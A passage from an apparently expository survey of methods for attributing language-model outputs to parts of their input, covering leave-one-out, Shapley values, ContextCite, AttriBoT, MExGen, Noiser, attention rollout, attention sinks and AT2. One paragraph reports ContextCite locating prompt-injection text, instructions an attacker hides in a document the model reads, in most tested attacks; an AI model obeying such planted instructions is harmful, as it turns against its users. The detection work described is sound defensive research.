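| Target with neither sentence | 0 | 0 |
| Target with only one of them | 1 | 0 |
| Target with both | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out scores of A and B | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values of A and B | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

If sentences A and B are each enough for the model to answer, removing only one changes nothing because the other is still there. Leave-one-out therefore gives both a score of 0, even though they are the only source of the answer. If the model needs both, removing either one prevents it from giving the answer, so each gets a score of 1 and the scores add up to 2.

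Shapley values, the rule behind AttnLRP's equal split, avoid this by averaging over the orders in which the sentences could be added. For $d$ sources and a target $f(S)$ that depends on the set $S$ of sources present, the value of source $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr)$$

When two sentences are redundant, the one that comes first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each averages ½. When the model needs both sentences, each also gets ½, like the two factors of a product in AttnLRP. Shapley values satisfy completeness, but they are the same in both cases, even though an editor could safely cut one of the sentences only in the first case.

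Neither method is wrong, because the target takes four values in each case and two scores can't convey all of them. Leave-one-out measures whether a sentence can be removed, while Shapley values measure something closer to how much credit the sentence should get for the answer. The difference matters in practice because real contexts contain a lot of repetition. A news article often states its main fact in the headline, the first paragraph and a picture caption.

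Exact Shapley values are also out of reach for long contexts. With 98 sentences, there are about $3 \times 10^{29}$ subsets. KernelSHAP, a method by Lundberg and Lee, estimates them from a sample. It builds on LIME, an earlier method for explaining classifiers, which runs the classifier on many altered copies of an input and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the attribution scores. Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights equal the Shapley values if the fit weights each altered copy, with $k$ of the $d$ pieces present, by

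$$\pi(k) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\, k\,(d-k)}$$

With four sources, a copy that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 0.25, and a copy that keeps two has a weight of 0.125. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty context, so the linear model must match the target exactly in both cases.

### ContextCite

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues built for language models that answer from supplied documents, also fits a linear model, but with a simpler sampling scheme. It has three steps:

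1. Split the context into sentences and draw random subsets, keeping each sentence with probability ½. The default number of subsets is small, such as 32.
2. Run the model on each subset and record the probability $p$ of the original response. Convert it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.99 into 4.6. Probabilities can't go above 1, but a linear model can, so this unbounded scale suits it better.
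3. Fit a linear model that predicts the converted probability from which sentences were present. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. The remaining weights are the scores.

In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs can determine 98 weights because few of the sentences matter. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences one at a time, usually only a handful changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more. According to sparse regression theory, the number of runs needed grows with $k \log d$, where $k$ is the number of sentences that matter and $d$ is the total. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the response. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each, so a linear model fitted well.

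Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two tests. The top-$k$ log-probability drop measures how far the log probability of the response falls when the $k$ highest-scoring sentences are removed together. The linear datamodeling score evaluates all the scores at once. To compute it, they drew new random subsets of the sentences, predicted the effect of each subset by adding up the scores of the sentences it keeps, and calculated the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. A value of 1 means that the predictions rank all the subsets correctly.

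The main comparison used two decoder-only models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require facts from several documents, and news summaries. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention weights, gradient norms and a measure of semantic similarity on both tests. Leave-one-out needed about five times as many runs on the Wikipedia articles, which averaged 166 sentences. ContextCite improved further with more runs, up to 256. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. A smaller comparison on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 also favoured ContextCite. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

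The two tests favor ContextCite and leave-one-out, because both tests measure the effects of removal and only these two methods use those effects to compute their scores. The linear datamodeling score also draws its subsets in the same way as ContextCite's training data. No method can beat leave-one-out on the first test when $k = 1$, since leave-one-out measures that drop directly. The results do show that the scores predict what they are meant to predict on new subsets, and heat maps usually come without such evidence.

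Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried replacing ContextCite's sampling scheme with KernelSHAP's weights. The original scheme found sentences with a larger effect, especially with few runs.

ContextCite still matched or beat the other methods when the sources were individual words in a reading-comprehension dataset, but its linear datamodeling scores were lower than for sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. A statement may depend on many words, so most weights are no longer zero, and words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, so their effects don't add up. The phrase "not bad" is an example of the second problem. Both problems affect any method that assigns one score per token.

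Redundancy also causes problems, which grow with the number of copies. If $m$ sentences each suffice for the answer, a linear model fitted equally to all subsets on the 0-to-1 target used above gives each sentence a weight of $1/2^{m-1}$. For two copies this is 1/2, the same as the Shapley value. For five copies it is 1/16, compared with a Shapley value of 1/5, because a random subset rarely excludes the other four. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linearity to fail in such cases and recommend holding back a few subsets to check the fit before trusting the scores.

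Low scores are therefore hard to interpret. In one random example, Llama-3-8B correctly stated that the Australian politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party, but the highest score in the article was 0.04, compared with 34.3 in a news summary. The model may have known Askin's party from training and hardly used the article, or the article may have given the party so often that no single sentence mattered. Running the model once more with the whole article removed would distinguish the two.

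A statement can also depend on the context indirectly. If the response is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the second sentence follows from the first. ContextCite leaves the first sentence in place while it removes parts of the document, so it may find no source for his age.

ContextCite does best when a single sentence is responsible for the output, as in prompt injection, where an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the model will read. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the planted text received the highest score in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 computer-optimised ones on Phi-3-mini, and in 90 of 91 successful optimised attacks on Llama-3-8B. The attacks it missed included some that changed the answer only slightly, for example by adding a false detail about a billiards player.

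### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Liu and colleagues accept leave-one-out scores as the goal and try to reach them with less computation. Their system, AttriBoT, combines four shortcuts.

In a decoder-only model, the keys and values at a position depend only on tokens up to that position. If the software removes sentence 50, it can therefore reuse everything the model computed and cached for sentences 1 to 49. In theory this halves the work without changing the scores, but Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 times.

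AttriBoT first scores whole paragraphs by removing each one in turn, keeps only those with the highest scores, and then removes single sentences from the shortened context. For a context of 100 sentences in ten equal paragraphs, plain leave-one-out runs the model 100 times on 99 sentences, processing 9,900 sentences in total. AttriBoT scores the paragraphs in ten runs on 90 sentences. If it keeps the best two, it scores their sentences in 20 runs on 19 sentences, for a total of 1,280.

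A smaller model can score a response written by a 70-billion-parameter model. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions about several documents, the sentence scores from Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters had correlations of 0.94 and 0.88, respectively, with those from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Pruning uses the small model to discard the least important sources, and the large model scores the rest. When the 8-billion-parameter model kept only its top ten sources, they included 85% of those that the large model scored unusually high.

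Together, the shortcuts can make the computation over 300 times faster, so scoring a response takes about a thirtieth of the time the large model needs to write it. Across three question-answering datasets, AttriBoT gave a better trade-off between speed and accuracy than attention weights, gradient norms, sentence similarity and ContextCite, where accuracy means recovering the sources with the highest leave-one-out scores. This is a fair test of an approximation to leave-one-out, but it puts ContextCite at a disadvantage because ContextCite estimates something else. It also doesn't test whether leave-one-out is the right thing to approximate.

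The coarse-to-fine shortcut relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97. This relationship can fail when the input is redundant. If a paragraph states the crucial fact twice, removing the paragraph has a large effect, but removing either sentence alone has none. If two paragraphs each state the fact once, both can score near zero and be dropped before the second stage.

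Using the smaller model is a more serious problem because its scores describe its own behaviour, not the large model's. The two models will usually identify the same sentence as containing the answer. They are more likely to differ when the large model has already learned the fact and ignores the sentence, which an analyst might want to discover. Liu and colleagues report that their shortcuts preserved agreement with human annotations better than agreement with the large model's own scores. At a 300-fold speedup, agreement with the annotations fell by only 10%. This suits users who want supporting passages, but it suggests that the approximations lose faithfulness faster than plausibility.

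### Long inputs and models that return only text

Many commercial models return text without probabilities, so a method cannot measure how the probability of a response changes when the input is altered. MExGen, the framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, solves this with scalarizers, functions that turn a response into a number. When probabilities are available, the scalarizer is the average log probability per token of the original response. Otherwise, the model writes a new response to each altered input, and the scalarizer measures its similarity to the original.

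In one illustration, when asked where Beyoncé was born, a model replies "She was born and raised in Houston". If removing a sentence from the input makes the model reply that the answer is not in the context, the new reply's similarity to the original is 0.01. If removing two words makes it reply "She was born in Houston", the similarity is 0.4. Similarity can be measured with BERTScore, which compares the words' vectors in an encoder model, or by the probability that a separate summarisation model would turn the new reply into the original.

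The choice of scalarizer affects attribution scores considerably. For news summaries by DistilBART, a small encoder-decoder model, scores based on log probabilities had rank correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with scores based on text similarity measures. Scores based on BERTScore and on another measure of similarity in meaning correlated at 0.91. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log probabilities whenever a model provides them.

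For long inputs, MExGen works from coarse to fine, as AttriBoT does, but returns scores for a mixture of sentences and smaller units. It scores the sentences, splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, and scores again. At each level the user can choose leave-one-out, C-LIME or L-SHAP, all of which require computation proportional to the number of units. C-LIME fits a linear model to five or ten altered inputs per unit, and L-SHAP computes Shapley values within a small neighbourhood of each unit. C-LIME and L-SHAP remove only a few units at a time, whereas ContextCite removes about half.

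To compare methods, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-scoring units first, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change. They mainly compared their own method with PartitionSHAP, an existing tool that estimates Shapley values for spans of text, and allowed it at least as many runs as their own method. The Llama 3 and Flan-UL2 models returned only text, so their results are on a different scale from the others.

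| Task | Model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM (summaries) | DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama-3-8B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
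| SQuAD (questions) | Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

Leave-one-out is the simplest of the methods, yet it usually scores within a few per cent of the best. PartitionSHAP trails in seven of the table's eight rows, but it also divides the text differently, so the gap doesn't show that Shapley values themselves work poorly. L-SHAP, which uses the same units as leave-one-out, does slightly better than it in most rows.

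Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked models to rank the parts of the input by their importance to a summary. These self-explanations did worse than MExGen in nearly every comparison. The large model DeepSeek-V3 came closest, scoring 13.5 on CNN/Daily Mail, the same as leave-one-out.

In a user study, 88 machine-learning practitioners compared explanations of DistilBART's summaries. More of them judged the BERTScore version faithful (57%) than the log-probability version (35%). Monteiro Paes and colleagues infer that having access only to a model's text output may sometimes be no disadvantage. But the participants could see only the text and the highlights, so their judgments are evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness, as the paper largely acknowledges in its list of limitations.

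### The trouble with cut-up text

Deleting "her" from "The teacher loses her job" leaves a translation model with an ungrammatical input. If the output changes, part of the change may be due to the lost information and part to the broken grammar. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) contrasts text with images, which remain recognisable after a little noise is added or a patch is masked. In text, even small edits can create an out-of-distribution input.

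Removing text can produce an unusual input, which is a problem when an analyst uses the score to explain how the model processed the intact text. It is not a problem for someone deciding whether to drop a document from a prompt, because removing the document shows exactly what the model does without it.

Removing whole sentences is the easiest way to keep the input close to normal text, since what remains is grammatical and still reads like an article. But a removal can change the meaning of the sentences that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John, so the removal introduces a new claim. Redundancy is also a problem. To discover that five sentences repeat one fact, a method has to remove all five at once, but the more it removes, the less the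 remainder resembles normal text. C-LIME can miss such groups because it keeps its inputs close to the original, while ContextCite catches more of them by running the model on half an article.

Another remedy is to replace words instead of deleting them. ReAGent, by Zhao and Shan, takes its replacements from RoBERTa, an encoder-only model trained to fill in missing words. It starts with random scores and repeats the following steps for one target token:

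1. Choose 30% of the input tokens at random and replace them with RoBERTa's predictions.
2. Measure the drop $\Delta p$ in the probability of the target token.
3. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens by $\log\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$ and lower all the others by the same amount. A drop of 0.4 gives a change of 0.85.
4. Convert the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1.

ReAGent replaces the lowest-scoring 70% of tokens and ends its loop if the target token is still among the model's top three predictions, which suggests that the replaced tokens were unimportant. The method needs only forward passes, so it works on any model whose output probabilities are available. Zhao and Shan report better scores for it than for seven other methods.

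RoBERTa's replacements read more naturally than gaps, but they make the results depend on a second model's predictions. If RoBERTa can predict a word from its neighbours, it may put the same word back, leaving the input unchanged. An important but predictable word can therefore get a low score. When RoBERTa predicts a different word, that word adds information of its own, so the drop reflects both the loss of the original word and the addition of the new one.

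### Noiser

Noiser, a method by Ghasemi Madani and colleagues, keeps every input token in place but adds random noise to its vector. It explains one predicted token at a time. For each input token, it searches for the largest amount of noise that can be added to that token's vector alone without changing the model's prediction. It then takes the smallest of these limits, $k_{\min}$, and adds noise of that strength to each token in turn. A token's score is the resulting drop in the probability of the original prediction.

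If the three tokens of a prompt tolerate noise of strength 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, Noiser tests all three at 0.2, just below the point where noise on the most sensitive token would change the prediction. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used ten different noise vectors to reduce the effect of chance. The search takes ten steps per token, so Noiser needs at least ten times as many runs as leave-one-out.

They compared it with nine other methods on six decoder-only models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. One task uses factual prompts such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of". LongRA places an irrelevant sentence between a clue ("Japan") and the word it should lead to ("Tokyo"), and WikiBio asks the model to continue a biography. The faithfulness test masks random parts of each token's vector, either masking high-scoring tokens more heavily or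 preserving them, and measures how the prediction changes. The numbers below are averages over the six models, on a logarithmic scale where 0 is the result for random scores. The paper uses "occlusion" to mean blanking out one part of the input at a time.

| Method | Factual prompts | LongRA | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.03 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
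| Gradient×input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |

Noiser ranked first for every model on every task. Its lead is large, but the test resembles the method, since both damage the tokens' vectors and measure the effect on the prediction. The LongRA averages may contain an error, because eight of the nine competing methods have identical results for the two Gemma models.

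The paper's own variations also cast doubt on the explanation for the lead. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues attribute it to the limit on the noise, which is supposed to keep inputs within the model's normal range. But on the factual prompts, noise without any limit scored 1.09, well above the best competitor's 0.59. A different limit, based on the length of the noise vector, averaged 1.72 and did better than $k_{\min}$ on both Gemma models. An unchanged prediction also doesn't prove that an input is normal, because a blurred vector corresponds to no word in the vocabulary.

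In a second test, another language model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, was given only the top-scoring half of the words in each factual prompt and predicted the missing answer. It succeeded 51% of the time with words chosen by occlusion and 45% with words chosen by Noiser. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues conclude that Noiser has the best success rate, but this holds for only one of the six models. Noiser did concentrate more of its total score on the selected words when the prediction was right. The researchers rightly present this as a test of plausibility, because Llama 3.3 predicts the answer from the words without access to what the original model did with them.

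## Attention weights as explanations

The model already computes attention weights each time it predicts a token, whereas perturbation methods need extra runs of the model and gradient methods need a backward pass. Attention weights are also easy to read. The weights of one head at one position are positive and sum to 1, so they look like shares of credit divided among the tokens.

A structural argument also supports using attention weights as explanations. Since information moves between positions only through attention, "teacher" could have no effect on the next token if every head in every layer gave it a weight of zero at all later positions. The weights show which positions each position draws information from, without a baseline or a fitted model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts that early studies found heads that specialised in grammatical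 relations, and maps that looked much like the way people read. It treats such maps as a source of hypotheses to test by disabling heads.

Attention weights show which tokens a position reads from, which is different from how much each token mattered to the output. In 2019, researchers began testing whether the weights could be used to estimate that importance.

### The dispute over text classifiers

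In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied models built around a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector, the hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and the model makes its prediction from that average. The tasks included judging film reviews, spotting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, and answering questions.

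"Attention is not Explanation" argues that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither expectation held consistently in its experiments. On film reviews, the rank correlation of attention with gradients was 0.37, and with leave-one-out scores about 0.3. On posts about baseball and hockey, neither correlation exceeded 0.14. Gradients and leave-one-out scores usually agreed with each other much better.

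For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states and changed only the weights. In one negative film review, the model attended mostly to "waste". Alternative weights that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction, and randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. For many texts, they found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. The main exception was texts about patients whom the model judged diabetic, probably because those predictions depend on a few telltale words.

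Mixing of information across words in the encoder can explain these results. If two hidden states would each move the prediction by −4 at full weight, attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same combined effect as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. A BiLSTM easily produces such similar hidden states, since each one can contain information from the whole text. When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

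In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test. They ignored the encoder and asked only whether the weights identify the hidden states that matter most to the attention layer's output. Using models that sorted texts into five or ten classes, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the decision changed. Removing the most-attended item usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in one set of models that attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision for 84% to 90% of documents.

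They then removed items in order of attention weight until the decision changed, and repeated the test in order of the gradient with respect to each weight. For 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals on more than half of the documents. In models without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the swapped weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the hidden states, using parameters learned with the rest of the model. Choosing new weights separately for each text doesn't show that a trained model could produce them. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

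Their experiments used BiLSTM classifiers with two classes. Fixing all attention weights to be equal barely lowered performance on the two news datasets (from 0.942 to 0.934 on the sports posts, for example), so those datasets provide no evidence about attention either way. They also trained a complete adversarial model to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently. It succeeded on all four remaining datasets, though its attention weights differed less from the original's than Jain and Wallace's had.

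Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each set of weights to a simple network that processes each word separately, and measured how well it classified the texts. The numbers are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST (sentiment) | IMDB (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
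| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most on three datasets and tied with the adversary's on the fourth, so trained attention is not arbitrary. The test shows that the weights pick out words useful for the task, but the original model may not have relied on those words. A doctor's highlights would presumably help the simple network too. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that the adversaries should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation, and that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether an explanation has to be faithful or only plausible.

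Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, saw no compelling reason to use attention rather than input saliency methods to explain predictions. The goal is usually to tell a developer which input tokens mattered most to a prediction, and saliency methods, such as gradients, are made for that. This is a good argument about purpose, but it doesn't show that saliency methods are accurate, and noisy gradients and arbitrary baselines are reasons to doubt that they are. Attention also takes less compute, which remains a reason to prefer it.

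### Why the dispute settles little for generators

None of the three experimental papers tested a text generator. Jain and Wallace left out translation and similar tasks. Serrano and Smith list multi-head attention and self-attention among the variants they didn't examine. They also warn that their main test would be too coarse for language modelling, where almost any removal might change the top prediction.

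The dispute has also moved to models with many more attention weights. The BiLSTM classifiers had one list of weights per text. *RCStat* (2025), which proposes a way to select attention heads, describes a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with 28 layers of 24 heads, or 672 weights for every pair of positions. Researchers must choose how to combine these weights before they can judge whether "the attention" is faithful.

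Context mixing, the suspected cause of the problem, does carry over to text generation models. A position in layer 20 can contain information from other words, so a high attention weight on that position isn't simply a high weight on the word there.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which traces the weights back through the layers to the input tokens. Let $W^{(\ell)}$ be the table of attention weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over its heads, with one row for each reading position. Rollout averages it with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, then multiplies the layers together:

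$$A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 W^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

Row $i$ of $R$ gives the scores of the input tokens for position $i$. For example, a two-layer decoder that has read "Anna lost her" predicts the next word from the position of "her".

| Reading position | Anna | lost | her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "lost": attention weights | 0.80 | 0.20 | |
| Layer 1, "lost": with residual | 0.40 | 0.60 | |
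| Layer 1, "her": attention weights | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Layer 1, "her": with residual | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Layer 2, "her": attention weights | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Layer 2, "her": with residual | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Rollout, "her" | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.48 |

Information from "Anna" can reach the final position by three routes. The direct route in layer 2 contributes 0.05, since the first position can attend only to itself in layer 1. The route through "lost" contributes 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14, and the route through "her" contributes 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06. The total is 0.25. In the raw weights of layer 2, "lost" scores seven times as much as "Anna", but rollout gives them almost equal scores because "lost" attended to "Anna" in layer 1.

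Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer encoder that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" symbol and compared the effects with the attention scores. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On DistilBERT, a pretrained encoder adapted to classify sentiment, they compared the attention scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

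Like the raw weights, rollout ignores both the feed-forward blocks and the value vectors. A weight of 0.35 therefore counts the same whether the value vector it multiplies is large or close to zero. Rollout also assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally in every layer and for every token, regardless of what the model actually adds. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore specifies that the "influence" it describes holds within the rollout approximation and is not the exact course of the hidden states.

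Rollout scores also don't depend on the predicted word. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies rollout to image classifiers, notes that the scores are the same whichever class the model predicts. In the Dutch translation example, rollout would give identical scores for *zijn* and *haar*, so it couldn't explain why the model chose the wrong pronoun.

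Rollout has a further problem in decoders, which Abnar and Zuidema pointed out from the start. More positions can attend to early tokens, so rollout is biased towards them. The first position can attend only to itself, so any credit that reaches it stays there. If ten layers all had the layer 1 weights in the table, "Anna" would receive 84% of the credit for the final position. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to before applying rollout to a decoder.

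Rollout has performed poorly on decoders. *AtMan* (2023), which introduced a perturbation method that alters attention weights, adapted rollout to generators for comparison. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, rollout reached an average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for AtMan. In Ghasemi Madani and colleagues' tests of decoder-only models, rollout scored no better than random on factual prompts. Unlike plain rollout, the gradient-weighted version that came close to AttnLRP on Llama 2 uses gradients, which depend on the chosen target.

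### Attention to uninformative tokens

Language models attend heavily to the first token, even without the bias that rollout adds. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that this pattern is useful to the models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, reports that the first token sometimes receives 20% to 50% of all attention, even when it only marks the start of the text.

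Translation models can have the same problem at the other end of the sentence. According to *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026), NLLB-200's decoder typically puts about 83% of its attention over the source sentence on the end-of-sentence marker and about 12% on content words. A heat map of these weights would make the model appear to translate mainly from the marker.

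The usual explanation for attention sinks is that softmax forces the weights to sum to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put the weight somewhere, and the first token is always available. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) instead traces the sink to a layer where the first token's vector suddenly becomes very large and almost the same for every input. However, large activations and sinks don't always occur together. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a change to the architecture cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, while the first token still received about 30% of the attention. Under either explanation, the first token's weight is little evidence of what it contributed to the answer.

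Dropping the first token and rescaling the other weights can make them more misleading. Suppose a head gives 0.95 to the first token, 0.03 to "her" and 0.02 to everything else. Rescaling raises the weight of "her" to 0.6, which makes a nearly inactive head look important. Sinks also vary in strength and position. *Surgery* (2026) found a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 of Llama-3-8B and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a word repeated many times can receive about as much attention as the first token.

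### Learning which heads to use

Averaging attention over all heads gives an idle head the same weight as one that copies the answer from the document. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) instead gives each head its own coefficient. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. One head in layer 19 attends to "27", "21" and "25", the distances in the answer, while two other heads attend to seemingly unrelated words.

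Their method, AT2, scores source $i$ as

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i)$$

$a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention from head $h$ in layer $\ell$ to the source, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the response's tokens. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the same for every text. Suppose source A gets 0.30 from the first head and 0.02 from the second, while source B gets 0.05 and 0.40. Plain averaging ranks B first, with 0.225 against 0.16. With coefficients of 2 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, A ranks first, with 0.602 against 0.14.

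AT2 learns the coefficients from ablations, that is, from the effects of removing sources:

1. Take 2,000 training examples, each with a prompt and a response that the model wrote.
2. For each example, draw 32 random subsets of the prompt's tokens, keeping each token with probability ½. Block all attention to the others and record the probability of a sentence from the response.
3. Start with equal coefficients, which is the same as averaging the heads. Adjust them until the summed scores of the tokens that remain correlate as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities, on the log-odds scale that ContextCite uses.

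ContextCite fits a new linear model for every response, whereas AT2 trains once per language model and can then score new responses without further ablations. Training takes the equivalent of about 64,000 forward passes. ContextCite needs at least 32 passes per response, so AT2 makes up for its training compute after roughly 2,000 responses.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with average attention, gradient norms, and ContextCite's approach using 32 to 256 ablations. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on four datasets of summaries and questions. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on two datasets, tracing its final answers back to the reasoning it had written first. They used the same two tests as for ContextCite, and removed the top five sources in the first test.

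AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradient norms, and it performed about as well as ContextCite's approach did with many ablations. It did so even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention was quite inaccurate. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and those learned on single tokens also worked for sentences.

On Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 scored a response in less than half the time of one forward pass and under an eighth of the time of one backward pass. That includes recomputing the attention weights, which is often necessary because efficient implementations such as FlashAttention don't store them.

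Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to discard less important passages before Llama or Phi answered HotpotQA questions. This improved the answers more than pruning with average attention or with 32 ablations per question. The result is good evidence that the scores are useful, but a method could also improve answers by finding passages the model should have used but didn't.

The comparison with average attention is the most informative result for the old dispute. Both methods use the same weights from the same model, and only the coefficients differ. On Phi-3.5-mini, the raw average predicts the effects of removal badly and the calibrated sum predicts them well. Attention weights therefore contain information about what the model relies on, but it takes ablations to find out which heads to read it from. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found no consistent pattern across models. The large coefficients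 were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini and spread more evenly in the other two models, so each new model needs its own training. (The PyPI page for the AT2 software offers ready-made coefficients for a few popular models.)

A head can have a large coefficient without having carried the information, because it may just attend to the same places as other heads that did. AT2 also can't represent interactions between tokens, such as two sentences that each make the other unnecessary. Like rollout, it can't take the predicted word into account, because the model computes its attention before it picks a word. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog", and attends to evidence for both. The AT2 scores at that step would be the same for either word.

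## Value-based measures of context mixing

AT2 needs ablations to determine which attention heads to rely on. Some of that information is already in the forward pass, because a head's output is a sum of value vectors multiplied by attention weights. If the first token has a weight of 0.95 but a value vector close to zero, it contributes almost nothing to that sum, and a token with a weight of 0.03 and a long value vector may contribute more.

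The effect of a head's output also depends on the residual vector it is added to, because the same addition can change a short vector much more than a long one. Both vectors can be read from the model and compared, so a measure need not assume, as attention rollout does, that they contribute equally.

Value-based methods are therefore a natural way to correct attention maps. They use the quantities that the model adds together and leave the input text unchanged. Most need only one forward pass.

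### The length of the weighted value vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed the simplest measure. Let $x_j$ be the vector at position $j$ when it enters the layer. A head's output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W_V + b_V)\, W_O$$

where $W_V$ and $b_V$ produce the value vector and $W_O$ is the output matrix. The score of token $j$ is the length of its term in the sum, $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. With attention weights of 0.95 and 0.03 and transformed vectors of length 0.1 and 5, the scores are 0.095 and 0.15, so the second token comes out ahead.

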